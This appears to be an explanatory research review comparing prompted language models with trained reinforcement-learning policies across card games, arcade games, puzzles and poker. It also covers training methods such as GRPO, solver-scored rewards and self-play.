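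The size of the gap between prompted and trained players therefore depends on which trained players are included. Gemma won 23% of its games against one of the networks and 7% against two others, equivalent to gaps of 210 and 449 points. Success within the league did not predict success against the language models, as the three networks that beat them most often finished 16th, 17th and 20th when the 20 networks played each other.

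Those three networks came from a recipe that forced the program to pick a fixed opponent at least 40% of the time. The language models won 7.3% of their games against them, compared with 14.8% against networks from an otherwise identical recipe without that rule. Ananda Kumar suggests that networks that mostly play copies of themselves become good at beating their own style, while varied opponents prepare them for unfamiliar play. That is plausible, but each recipe had only one random seed, so the experiment needs repeating.

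### Small trained policies in MindGames

Some teams at the 2025 MindGames competition also let small networks choose the moves. One team's network had about 6.8 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion in the language models that many other teams used. The network represented the game as a graph, with a node for each battlefield in Colonel Blotto or each word in Codenames, and chose among six learned strategies.

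Language models helped train this network but did not play. After training with PPO alone, the network won 58.4% of its Colonel Blotto games, and it made the mistake of putting more than 60% of its troops on one battlefield 14.2% of the time. The team then had two language models propose actions, tested each proposal in four simulated continuations, and used the results to train a teacher for the network to imitate. Imitating the teacher raised the win rate to 67.9%, and further training raised it to 78.4% over 1,000 games.

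Imitating the teacher raised the network's win rate against language models from 46.2% to 55.6%. *MINDGAMES* doesn't name those opponents or give the number of games, so this is weak evidence that the small network was the better player. The result does suggest that a language model's knowledge of a game can help in training even if a much smaller network makes the decisions. The team did not finish in the top three.

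Another team built a hybrid for Secret Mafia, a hidden-role game. Word lists and a small language model with fixed weights turn the conversation into numbers. A separate network estimates each player's role and chooses whom to accuse or vote for, and templates turn its choice into a sentence. The network learned by imitating 300 demonstrations from a rule-based program, which took less than half an hour on one consumer graphics card. The team tried to improve the network through self-play with PPO but gave up because it played worse. The self-play networks began to choose invalid targets, and most decisions had no immediate result to learn from.

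### Learning from a hundred games

A language model can do better than a trained policy when practice is scarce. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger gave GPT-4o a record of 100 practice games in its prompt and compared it with networks trained on 100,000 games. Besides PPO, they used DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and A2C (advantage actor–critic), a method related to PPO. The table gives the average reward over 100 test games, all from October 2024.

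| Player | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 100 practice games | 0.20 | 0.66 | −696.6 |
| GPT-4o, practice games with false rewards | −0.12 | 0 | −807.5 |
| GPT-4o, no practice games | −0.07 | 0 | −568.9 |
| PPO | 0.04 | 0.67 | −100 |
| DQN | −0.04 | 0.61 | −100 |
| A2C | −0.02 | 0.62 | −100 |

Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger say that GPT-4o outperformed the trained policies at blackjack, but its lead is small enough to be luck. Each game ends in +1, 0 or −1, so the averages of two equally good players over 100 games can easily differ by 0.16. Even perfect play at this version of blackjack loses slightly in the long run, so GPT-4o's average of +0.20 must include some luck.

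In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner without falling into a hole. GPT-4o never reached the corner without practice games, or when Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger replaced the rewards in its record of those games with random ones. With the true rewards, it did about as well as PPO. It must therefore have learned from the rewards, and it did so with a thousandth as many games as PPO.

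However, GPT-4o and PPO may not have played under the same conditions. GPT-4o's games lasted 6.4 moves on average, while PPO's lasted almost 35. The shortest route takes six moves, and on the standard slippery lake a player moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. A player who succeeds in two-thirds of games on that lake should need far more than six moves. GPT-4o probably played on a less slippery lake. If so, the similar scores don't show similar skill.

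No player completed Taxi, the game of collecting and delivering a passenger. The trained policies learned to avoid the ten-point penalty for an illegal pick-up or drop-off by driving around for all 100 moves, losing one point per move. GPT-4o's average score implies about 66 such penalties per game, even though a script described the position to it in words. It did better without the practice games, perhaps because the long record was distracting. Taxi has only 500 states and simple reinforcement learning can solve it, so these three trained policies were weak examples of what training can do.

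### Arcade games and puzzles

A language model should have an early advantage over a reinforcement learning policy in a game new to both, because it can read the rules while an untrained network plays at random until it learns from rewards. Small language models failed to use this advantage in hexfolk, but a stronger one did in some arcade games.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts a collection of 118 small two-dimensional games for language models. The rules of each game are written in a short formal language, so researchers can add new games quickly. At every step, the model receives a map of text characters, the coordinates of the objects, the rules in plain English, some strategy advice and the possible actions. It gets no record of earlier steps and cannot simulate the game.

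They compared several players on six of the games, with five levels per game and five runs per level for each language model. The table shows the share of runs won. Gemini 2.5 Pro played without its reasoning phase. The last two players are search programs that can simulate future positions.

| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Realsokoban | Sokoban | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% |
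| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 54.5% | 0% | 50% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 0% | 36% | 4% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| DQN | 56% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLETS (search) | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 100% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 24% |

OpenAI's o3-mini did at least as well as both trained policies in every game. Its leads in Sokoban and Zelda are too large to be chance with 25 runs, but its lead over PPO in Aliens could be. The other language models did much worse than the trained policies in Aliens, a shooting game, so the result depends on the model as well as the type of game.

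o3-mini probably succeeded because rewards are rare in these puzzles. PPO and DQN learn only when something they do earns or loses points. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a network that moves at random may almost never finish a level, so it has little to learn from. A language model has the goal from the start because the prompt explains it. In Aliens, where shooting brings frequent rewards, the trained policies did much better.

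PPO and DQN scored close to zero in most of these games, but longer training or a better method could raise their scores, so the results don't show that o3-mini would beat a well-trained policy. The search programs had the best scores in four of the six games. Li and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that language models often do worse than both planning programs and reinforcement learning, but in their own comparison the strongest language model trailed only the planning programs.

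Julian Togelius, a New York University (NYU) professor and one of the researchers behind the benchmark, was much harsher about language models in an interview. NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him as saying, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." That is fair for some of the tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini, which won only about 10% of its runs across the full set of games, many of which are easy for people. But the models in the table date from spring 2025 or earlier, and a model that loses to people can still beat a poorly trained network.

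### Commercial video games

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 12 popular video games, including Super Mario, Pokémon Red and StarCraft II. Its main comparison includes no trained policies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average rank, but its results were uneven. It reached 83% of the story goals in Pokémon Red, travelled 38% of the way through Super Mario, and scored 13% in the fighting game Street Fighter III.

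In StarCraft II, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o won all their games against the built-in opponent. Judging by the spread of the other models' scores, each model played only about four games. Beating the built-in opponent is also much easier than reaching Grandmaster level, the top league for human players, as DeepMind's trained policy AlphaStar did in 2019. The harness made the task easier still by limiting the models to 72 actions, such as training a unit or starting a building.

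Model rankings can also change with the opponent. Against the computer in Street Fighter III, o3-mini and GPT-4o scored higher than Minitron-8B, a small model from NVIDIA. When eight language models fought each other, Minitron-8B came first. Each pair played only three rounds, so chance may explain much of the change, but it is another reason not to use results from one kind of match to predict results in another.

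In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. This requires many steps, from collecting wood with bare hands to finding an underground fortress. The agents divided the work through the game's chat, wrote 2,783 programs and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They played on the Easy setting without human intervention and died 605 times.

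Faldor and colleagues believe that no AI agents had completed Minecraft on their own before. Earlier researchers had trained policies for the game on recorded or simulated play, so general models have gone further than specialised ones on this task. However, the agents relied on tools. The programs controlled the characters from moment to moment, and the agents used a software library with ready-made commands for actions such as digging and crafting, while some trained policies had to work with a simulated keyboard and mouse. In *Orak*, the models also played Minecraft by writing code.

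### Cost and time per move

A small trained network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers, while a language model needs a pass for every token it writes, and each pass involves far more computation. In the arcade games of Li and colleagues, one step used about 5,000 tokens with a standard model and 8,000 with a reasoning model, partly because the prompt repeated the rules each time. A 200-step level would use about 1.6 million tokens with the reasoning model. The benchmark pauses the game until the model replies, which a real-time game would not do.

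Long histories add to the cost of prompting. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger spent only $145 on all their experiments, but their prompted player has to process the record of 100 practice games again at every move. A network trained on 100,000 games doesn't need to process them again, because training has already changed its weights.

In MindGames, the hybrid Secret Mafia player took about five seconds per reply, while its team said that rivals relying heavily on language models took more than 40 seconds. Much of that difference may come from how many times each team called a model. A GPT-5 agent that finished second in the division without a size limit took only 3.2 seconds on average.

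The difference in speed also determines how much a player can practise. Gemma needed about 31 replies per game of Exploding Kittens. The five teacher networks and one league run played a total of 2.5 million games, which would have taken Gemma about 77 million replies. In the final tournament, Ananda Kumar let each trained network play 2,000 games against every other but only 200 against each language model, because the language models were slow.

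A trained policy has a large cost before its first real game and a tiny one afterwards. If training costs *T*, a game costs *a* with the trained policy and *b* with the prompted player, the trained policy becomes cheaper after

T / (b − a)

games. A game of chess with Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting costs about $0.35. A hypothetical policy that cost $1,000 to train and almost nothing to run would therefore be cheaper after about 2,900 games.

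For a long task that someone wants to complete only once, a language model can be the cheaper choice. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* estimates that the tokens in that run cost $520, or about 19 cents per program. Each agent wrote a new program every two to two and a half minutes. One program can contain many moves, so the agents didn't need a new reply each time a character took a step.

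## Why do models that know the rules still choose weak moves?

In Exploding Kittens, an attack card makes the opponent take two turns in a row. An opponent who replies with another attack card takes neither turn and makes the first player take four. Each extra turn is another chance of drawing the Exploding Kitten. Ananda Kumar calls this reply "stacking" and considers it the strongest tempo move in the game.

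When the trained networks played each other, they stacked 31.9% of their attacks. Gemma-4-31B stacked 3.7% and Qwen3-30B 0.6%, although the prompt stated the stacking rule word for word. Qwen's written reasoning included a good discussion of the odds of drawing a bad card, but the model didn't use the stacking rule when it mattered.

A player can stack only while owing at least two turns, so the stacking rate depends on how often the opponent attacks. The random player attacks often, and 104 of Gemma's 246 stacked attacks came from the 200 games against it. But fewer opportunities can't explain most of the gap. Against the trained networks, which also played each other, Gemma stacked 2.4% of its attacks and Qwen 0.4%. The random player, by chance, stacked 5.5% of its attacks against Gemma and 6.8% against Qwen.

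Qwen played about 1.9 attacks per game and Gemma 1.5, while a trained network played just under one, so the language models weren't reluctant to use the card either. Stacking requires a player to hold an attack until the opponent attacks, and the language models may have played theirs too early. Ananda Kumar doesn't report how often they could have stacked but chose another move.

### Observation, belief and action

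*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) splits a decision into an observation (what the prompt contains), a belief (an estimate of something hidden, such as the opponent's card or habits) and an action (the move). A weak move can come from a bad estimate, or from a good estimate that has too little influence on the choice.

The experiments tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a larger version of Kuhn poker and a party game about a secret word, as well as repeated games in which two players choose A or B at the same time. In the repeated games, the opponent played A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from earlier rounds.

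The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. One was to ask the model. The other used the network's hidden state, the list of numbers *h* that it has computed by the end of the prompt, just before it answers. They trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict the hidden fact from those numbers. For an opponent of one of two types, it has the form

P(type 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

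Training the probe changes only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, not the language model. If the probe then works on new games, the hidden state must contain the information.

A probe might still do the inference itself, using a record of past moves stored in the hidden state. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the payoffs and past moves. It predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, which isn't surprising because those probabilities are close to a simple average. But it identified the opponent's type no better than chance, while the probe did much better, so the language model had done some of the inference for that question at least.

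In four of the five main tests, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's stated ones. With the two larger models, the probe identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the types differed only in how often they played A, but less than 65% of the time when the types also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds.

The estimates also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. If one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, then by Bayes' rule each A should divide the odds of the first type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25. Changes in the models' internal estimates followed this rule fairly closely at first, but by round ten the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value.

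### What a good estimate is worth

One of the prompts in the study gives the model these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the opponent plays A with probability *q*, the expected points are

A: 3.7q + 9.1(1 − q) = 9.1 − 5.4q

B: 8.5q + 4.2(1 − q) = 4.2 + 4.3q.

B is better whenever *q* is above about 0.505. If a model estimates *q* at 0.7, its best response is B, which has an expected score of 7.21 points against 5.32 for A. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because B is still better if the true value is 0.6, by 6.78 points to 5.86. But a model that correctly estimates *q* at 0.7 and then picks A half the time loses an average of almost one point per round.

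In about 95% of the open-weight models' games, the best response to the model's internal belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. That figure includes very small gains, such as those available to a model that already plays the better action 99% of the time. The average loss was still substantial. Llama's play closed 34% of the gap between random and perfect play, and the best response to its internal belief would have closed about 97%.

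GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model run without reasoning, did much better. The researchers could not probe its hidden states, so they used its stated beliefs. The best response to those beliefs had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in only 8.5% of trials with two actions, but in 28.1% of trials with three.

Some of the open-weight models' losses came from a preference for certain letters. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but when B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first, so it depended on the label, not the position. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B.

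Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the model's internal beliefs affect its choices by shifting its hidden state along the probe's direction, as if it had a different estimate of the opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices towards the expected ones in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the choices more, but it didn't consistently raise the payoff.

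The action prompts in these experiments required the model to reply with a single letter. A model without a separate reasoning phase could not write out the two sums above, so its result shows how well it chooses without working anything out.

### Stating a rule without applying it

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined models that could write out intermediate steps before choosing a move. In Texas hold'em, the models had to estimate their equity (the chance of winning the hand) and the pot odds (the cost of a call as a share of the pot after calling), then restate a rule from the prompt and give a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

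In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and correctly restated the rule, which required a raise. The model called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength".

Misapplying the rule accounted for 33% of Haiku's classifiable errors. Another 38% came from poor estimates of equity, and the rest were close decisions. When Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose a more cautious action than the rule required 99.5% of the time. A model that was just bad at comparing numbers would presumably err in both directions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so prompting can partly correct the excess caution.

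The rule is crude, and calling with a 42% chance of winning against several opponents may be good poker. Wang's result therefore shows that Haiku often breaks a rule it has just restated, but not that breaking the rule makes it play worse.

Models almost always took the action they had stated. The stated and actual actions differed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A parser that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" gave a mismatch rate of 26% for Haiku, mainly because it picked up actions that the model had considered and rejected. The same parsing error may explain some reports that models say one thing and do another.

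Lin, Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.1-mini grade poker reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. The strongest model they graded, o4-mini, scored 1.85 for acting in line with its reasoning but only 1.56 for getting the facts of the hand right.

Wang also tested whether a rule in the prompt helps when the model must answer without written reasoning. Haiku's actions agreed with the reference rule 53.1% of the time without the rule in the prompt and 54.6% with a version of it. Flash-Lite's agreement fell from 55.9% to 49.3% when the rule was added. The failure to use the attack rule in Exploding Kittens is therefore not an isolated case.

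### Greediness and habit

A model has to try enough options to learn something before it can act on its experience. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the main task, the model has 50 presses on a row of coloured buttons to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average.

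With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average, and the larger two tried about six and a half. After about ten presses, the models stopped trying new buttons and stuck with the best one they had found, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. When they did not write out their reasoning, all three models tried about a quarter of the buttons.

The smallest model also had a strong frequency bias, meaning it repeated the most common action in its prompt even if the reward was poor. When the history contained a long run of one button, it chose that button 96% of the time. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

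The researchers then asked the largest model to follow a standard method, the upper confidence bound. It gives each button the score

average reward + √(1 / number of presses),

and an untried button has an infinite score. In one of their examples, green has paid 1.41, red 0.45 and blue −1.91, with one press each, while yellow and orange are untried. Green scores 2.41, the highest of the tried buttons, but the method says to press yellow or orange next.

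The model's calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it chose that button in only 21% of cases and the best button it had already tried in about 60% (the paper gives both 58% and 64%). This looks like a larger version of Haiku's failure to apply its own rule.

Reinforcement learning reduced these problems but did not remove them. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, using the rewards from the buttons. After training, the share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. It repeated a button 35% of the time after a short run of that button, down from 70%, but still repeated buttons too often after long runs. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

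A simpler change, having the harness make the model try every button once at the start, helped even more. With it, the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched the upper-confidence-bound method. The model could evidently compare the buttons' rewards after trying each one, so its main weakness was exploration.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and was prompted to reason briefly in this task, so newer models may be less greedy. The finding also applies mainly to games where players learn from rewards during play. In Exploding Kittens, the only result comes at the end of the game, and the prompt already described the best use of an attack.

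### Do models look ahead?

Another possible reason for weak moves is that models don't consider what happens next. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board where players may place a piece on any empty square. They held a tournament of 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves and replies mentioned in it.

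Across models, the deepest line in a tree averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had estimated four to six for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but after controlling for the number of first moves considered, looking deeper made no measurable difference to how often they won.

They then tested whether the deeper parts of a tree influenced the choice. A formula *h* scores a position by counting features such as three in a row, and the value of a position *s* with replies *s′* in the tree is

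V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max V(s′),

with the minimum instead of the maximum when the opponent is to move. If γ is 1, only the ends of the lines count. If γ is 0, only the position right after the first move counts. For every model, the value of γ that best predicted its moves was close to zero.

For three models, Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning and let the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When they restored only the text about that move and its immediate effects, the figure fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

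This is fairly strong evidence that the written lookahead did little, but it may understate the lookahead's effect, because a paragraph about the first move may include a conclusion, such as "this wins", that the model reached by looking further ahead. The result also comes from only one small game.

A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of the computation behind its move. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model trained on noughts and crosses described a board with one O and six empty squares as having two Os and one empty square, then chose an optimal move. A network can also look ahead without writing anything. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites research that found representations of good moves up to three steps ahead inside Leela Chess Zero, a network trained for chess.

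*SAGE* (2026) reviews several systems that search through future positions with a language model's help, and reports that they improved play. This doesn't prove that a lack of lookahead caused the weak moves, because search helps almost any player, including AlphaZero.

### Telling the explanations apart

Label bias doesn't explain the missing stacked attacks well. An attack has the same name whether or not the player owes turns, and the language models played it often. Shuffling the options in hexfolk also didn't clearly help. Labels did affect choices in the repeated games, as swapping the letters showed.

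A more plausible explanation is that language models are trained on text rather than outcomes. A model can learn from rulebooks what an attack does without losing a game because it wasted one. The trained networks played over a million games in which such mistakes could lead to a loss. Schmied and colleagues also suspect that frequency bias comes from learning to imitate text, which would explain why training on rewards reduced it.

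But a model may not use everything it has learned from text. Li and colleagues suggest that language models were trained on plenty of good poker advice but have trouble matching it to the hand they are playing. The code that more than halved GPT-5.5's losses both selected relevant advice and removed weak options, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the advice.

There is strong evidence that some models choose weak moves because they spend too little time reasoning. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at two reasoning settings, and it considered more moves and won more often at the higher one. The chess ratings also support this explanation for some models, but not for GPT-5.5.

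Changing one part of the Exploding Kittens prompt at a time could separate these explanations:

| Change | Explanation supported if stacking rises |
|---|---|
| State the effect of each legal move, such as "the opponent takes four turns" | Too little lookahead |
| Rename the moves or shuffle their order | Label bias |
| Add a record of past games and their results | Lack of experience with outcomes |
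| Allow much longer reasoning | Too little reasoning time |

The first and last changes could produce the same improvement, because a model with more time can work out the effects itself. Combining them would help show which was missing. If longer reasoning adds nothing once the prompt states the effects, the model probably needed the time to look ahead. The harness should also record every position where stacking is possible, so that a change in the opponent's behaviour can't affect the result.

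Some of the explanations apply less to newer reasoning models. In the tests by Sobotka and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed little label bias. Claude often estimated the opponent's strategy in its reasoning before choosing. Both models also identified the opponent's type better when red and blue rounds made the task more complex, presumably because they could use the additional evidence. Their estimates still became less responsive to new evidence over time, but more slowly.

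Reasoning models also seem less likely to fail to apply a stated rule. In Wang's poker games, DeepSeek-Reasoner failed to apply the rule in 3.1% of its decisions, and Haiku in 11.3%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors came mostly from poor estimates of its equity, which more careful use of the rule would not correct.

The evidence on lookahead is harder to update. All the models that Chen and colleagues analysed, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, chose moves as if only the first move counted. GPT-5 also played in the tournament, but OpenAI releases only summaries of its reasoning, so this method can't show whether the strongest closed models make better use of lookahead.

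## Can training give a language model the strength of a specialised policy?

Training on a game can turn a small language model that plays worse than random into one that beats much larger models. In most published experiments, the trained model still plays much worse than programs built for the same game. One exception is a chess model from Princeton University, which has a rating close to a typical grandmaster's but contains a specialised chess network.

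### Imitation, then reward

Training usually starts with imitation. Researchers collect positions with good replies and adjust the model's weights to make each token of those replies more probable, the same method used to train it on ordinary text. Imitation quickly teaches the format and some typical moves. But the examples only cover positions that the demonstrator reached, so they help little once the model has made its own mistake.

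Reinforcement learning usually follows, with the model learning from its own play. For a network like AlphaZero's, an action is a move. For a language model, it is usually the whole reply *y*, including the reasoning, and training changes the weights in the direction

A · ∇ log P(y | prompt) = A · Σ ∇ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

Here ∇ is the change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. The advantage *A* is how much better the result was than expected. If *A* is positive, training makes every token in the reply more probable, including those in any false statements in the reasoning. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same task several times. *A* for each attempt is its result minus the average result, divided by the standard deviation, as in the Exploding Kittens training.

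Liu and colleagues trained ChessArena's Qwen3-8B-Chess in this order. The model first imitated about 12,000 texts about chess, and then about 22,000 replies from larger models, such as GPT-4.1, whose final move was among Stockfish's top three. Reinforcement learning used 56,000 positions, with eight replies to each and the reward

R = 0.1 × (correct format) + 0.3 × (legal move) + 0.6 × (top-three move),

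where each bracket is 1 or 0. The model never learned from the result of a game. Liu and colleagues considered single moves sufficient because Stockfish had already looked far ahead when it chose the top three.

The results depended heavily on how moves were rewarded. Training collapsed when only top-three moves earned a reward. In another trial, with 10,000 positions, the reward depended on a move's rank among all the legal moves, and the model chose a top-three move only 12.7% of the time, less often than a random player. Under such a reward, the tenth-best of 30 moves still earns two-thirds of the maximum, so the reward only weakly favours the best one.

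With the final reward and a list of legal moves, the model's share of top-three moves rose from 13.4% before training to 23.4% after imitation and 40.2% after reinforcement learning. Its ChessArena rating rose from 1335 to 1612 and then to 1776. The 1776 rating is higher than GPT-4.1's 1686, but it comes from only 16 games, so the difference could be chance.

Maia-1100, the network that imitates amateur players, is rated 2220. By the Elo formula, the trained model would score about 7% against it. The trained model also solved only 10.5% of the chess puzzles, while Maia-1100 solved 74.6%. Training therefore made a small model as strong as much larger language models from 2025, but still weaker than a specialised network of modest strength.

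### One reward for a whole game

In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Suppose a model makes four good moves, pushes a box into a corner on the fifth, and keeps moving for another 30 turns. The final reward is zero, and training treats all 35 replies alike, so the four good moves become less probable along with the fifth. As in the Exploding Kittens training, such errors average out only over many games.

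Hard puzzles cause a further problem for group methods such as GRPO. If every attempt at a puzzle fails, each result equals the group's average, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B solved 1.1% of the Rush Hour puzzles in the CAST study. If each of eight attempts had that chance of success, all eight would fail 92% of the time.

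CAST, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, uses a solver to score every turn. Let *N* be the smallest number of moves needed to win from a given position. The score is

d = N(before the move) − N(after the move).

A move along a shortest solution scores +1, and a move that makes no progress scores 0. A move that makes the puzzle unsolvable scores minus the number of moves that were left to the solution. In the Sokoban example, such a push made 20 moves from the solution would score −20.

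A few scores like that could dominate the training, so Wang and colleagues compress them with

asinh(d) = ln(d + √(d² + 1)),

which turns 1 into 0.88 and −20 into −3.69. They then divide by the typical size of the scores in the batch, multiply by 0.1, and add the result to the ordinary advantage. The final reward still counts, but a good move in a lost game now gets more credit than the move that lost it.

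Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, this amounts to imitating the solver in the positions the model itself reaches. This addresses the main weakness of imitating recorded games. The solver is used only in training, so the tests still measure how the model plays without tools.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The third column uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO on which CAST builds.

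| Puzzles | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Final reward only | With solver scores | Claude Opus 4.6, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 44.3 | 71.9 | 77.0 | 82.5 |
| Minesweeper | 4.5 | 29.8 | 44.7 | 64.6 |
| Rush Hour | 1.1 | 32.5 | 64.7 | 92.6 |
| Average | 16.6 | 44.7 | 62.1 | 79.9 |
| Average, harder levels | 5.9 | 18.7 | 28.4 | 64.0 |

The solver scores helped in all three games, though the gain in Rush Hour looks overstated because plain GRPO solved 53.8% of those puzzles without a solver. The model trained with solver scores matched DAPO's best results with 50–60% of the training steps, and consulting the solver added less than 0.01% to the training time.

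The specialised players here are the solvers. They had confirmed that every test puzzle could be solved, so a perfect score was possible in Sokoban and Rush Hour. The trained model fell well short of the solvers in both games, and the gap was wider on harder levels. It also did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger general model that had no such training.

Many games have no exact solver. For Rush Hour, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the solver with a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each position. The language model's final score was only slightly lower than with the solver, so a specialised network can also serve as the teacher.

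### Self-play and the choice of opponent

Self-play can provide a score for each move without a solver. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen2-7B play six games from GTBench against itself, 1,000 times each. They scored each move by how often the player who made it in a given position went on to win. They then trained the model to imitate the moves that scored above 0.5, and a second stage of training made those moves even more likely and the others less likely.

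Counting wins in this way requires the same positions to recur, so it suits small games such as noughts and crosses better than chess. Self-play worked better than practice against a random player or a search program. The untrained model won only about 5% of its games against the strongest search program, so those games contained few good moves to learn from.

These are its average scores across the six games, with draws counted as half a win:

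| Opponent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| Random player | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 5.8% | 10.6% |

The last opponent is a search program that runs up to 1,000 simulations per move. Almost all of the improvement against it came from Kuhn poker, where the model's score rose from 20.9% to 45%. In the other five games, its average score rose from 2.7% to 3.7%, and it still lost every game of Connect Four and Nim. Training brought the model level with GPT-4 Turbo but hardly any closer to a simple specialised program.

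Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used self-play with the final result as the only reward. A single Qwen3-4B model played both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Because one seat can be better than the other, they kept a running average *b* of the results for each game and seat, and used

A = R − b

as the advantage. Winning from the worse seat therefore counted for more. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and produced little more than its move.

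Training raised the model's average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5% across six games, three of which it had trained on. But the model started as a base model, which had only learned to continue text. The ordinary instruction-tuned version averaged 57.6% without the game training. In Pig Dice, the base model won 0.2% of games, the instruction-tuned version 97.6% and the trained model 99.8%. Pig Dice accounts for about 17 of the 41 points gained on average, and much of that contribution probably comes from learning to follow instructions.

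The main results compare the model only with other language models and a random player. Yet good specialised opponents would be easy to find, since noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker both have known perfect strategies.

Arumugam and colleagues came closer to such a test by training models to be hard to exploit. Their reward subtracts a penalty based on how much a pool of hostile opponents wins from the model. In Kuhn poker, both of their four-billion-parameter models reached a point where the pool had no advantage. This is a weaker result than zero exploitability, because the pool may lack an opponent that exploits a particular weakness in the model, such as never bluffing.

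It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. If every attempt in a group gets the same penalty, the group's average falls by the same amount and the penalty cancels out of the advantage. Arumugam and colleagues explain this and say they calculate the penalty separately for each attempt, but their published pseudocode subtracts one shared penalty from all of them. They also found that imitation alone made the models easier to exploit in every game, so good demonstrations don't guarantee a sound policy.

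### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

Unlike AlphaZero's networks, a language model has abilities outside its game, and practice at the game may even improve them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The Qwen3-4B base model's average rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its training contained no such problems. Models already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Ordinary training might therefore have produced some of the base model's gain.

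CAST started from an instruction-tuned model, so its results are more informative on this point. After the model practised one of the puzzles, its success rate at household tasks in a text simulation rose from 30.2% to 37.9% on average, and its success rate in a simulated online shop rose from 18.8% to 22.7%. Training with DAPO on the final reward alone left the household success rate almost unchanged at 30.4% and lowered the shop success rate to 16.6%.

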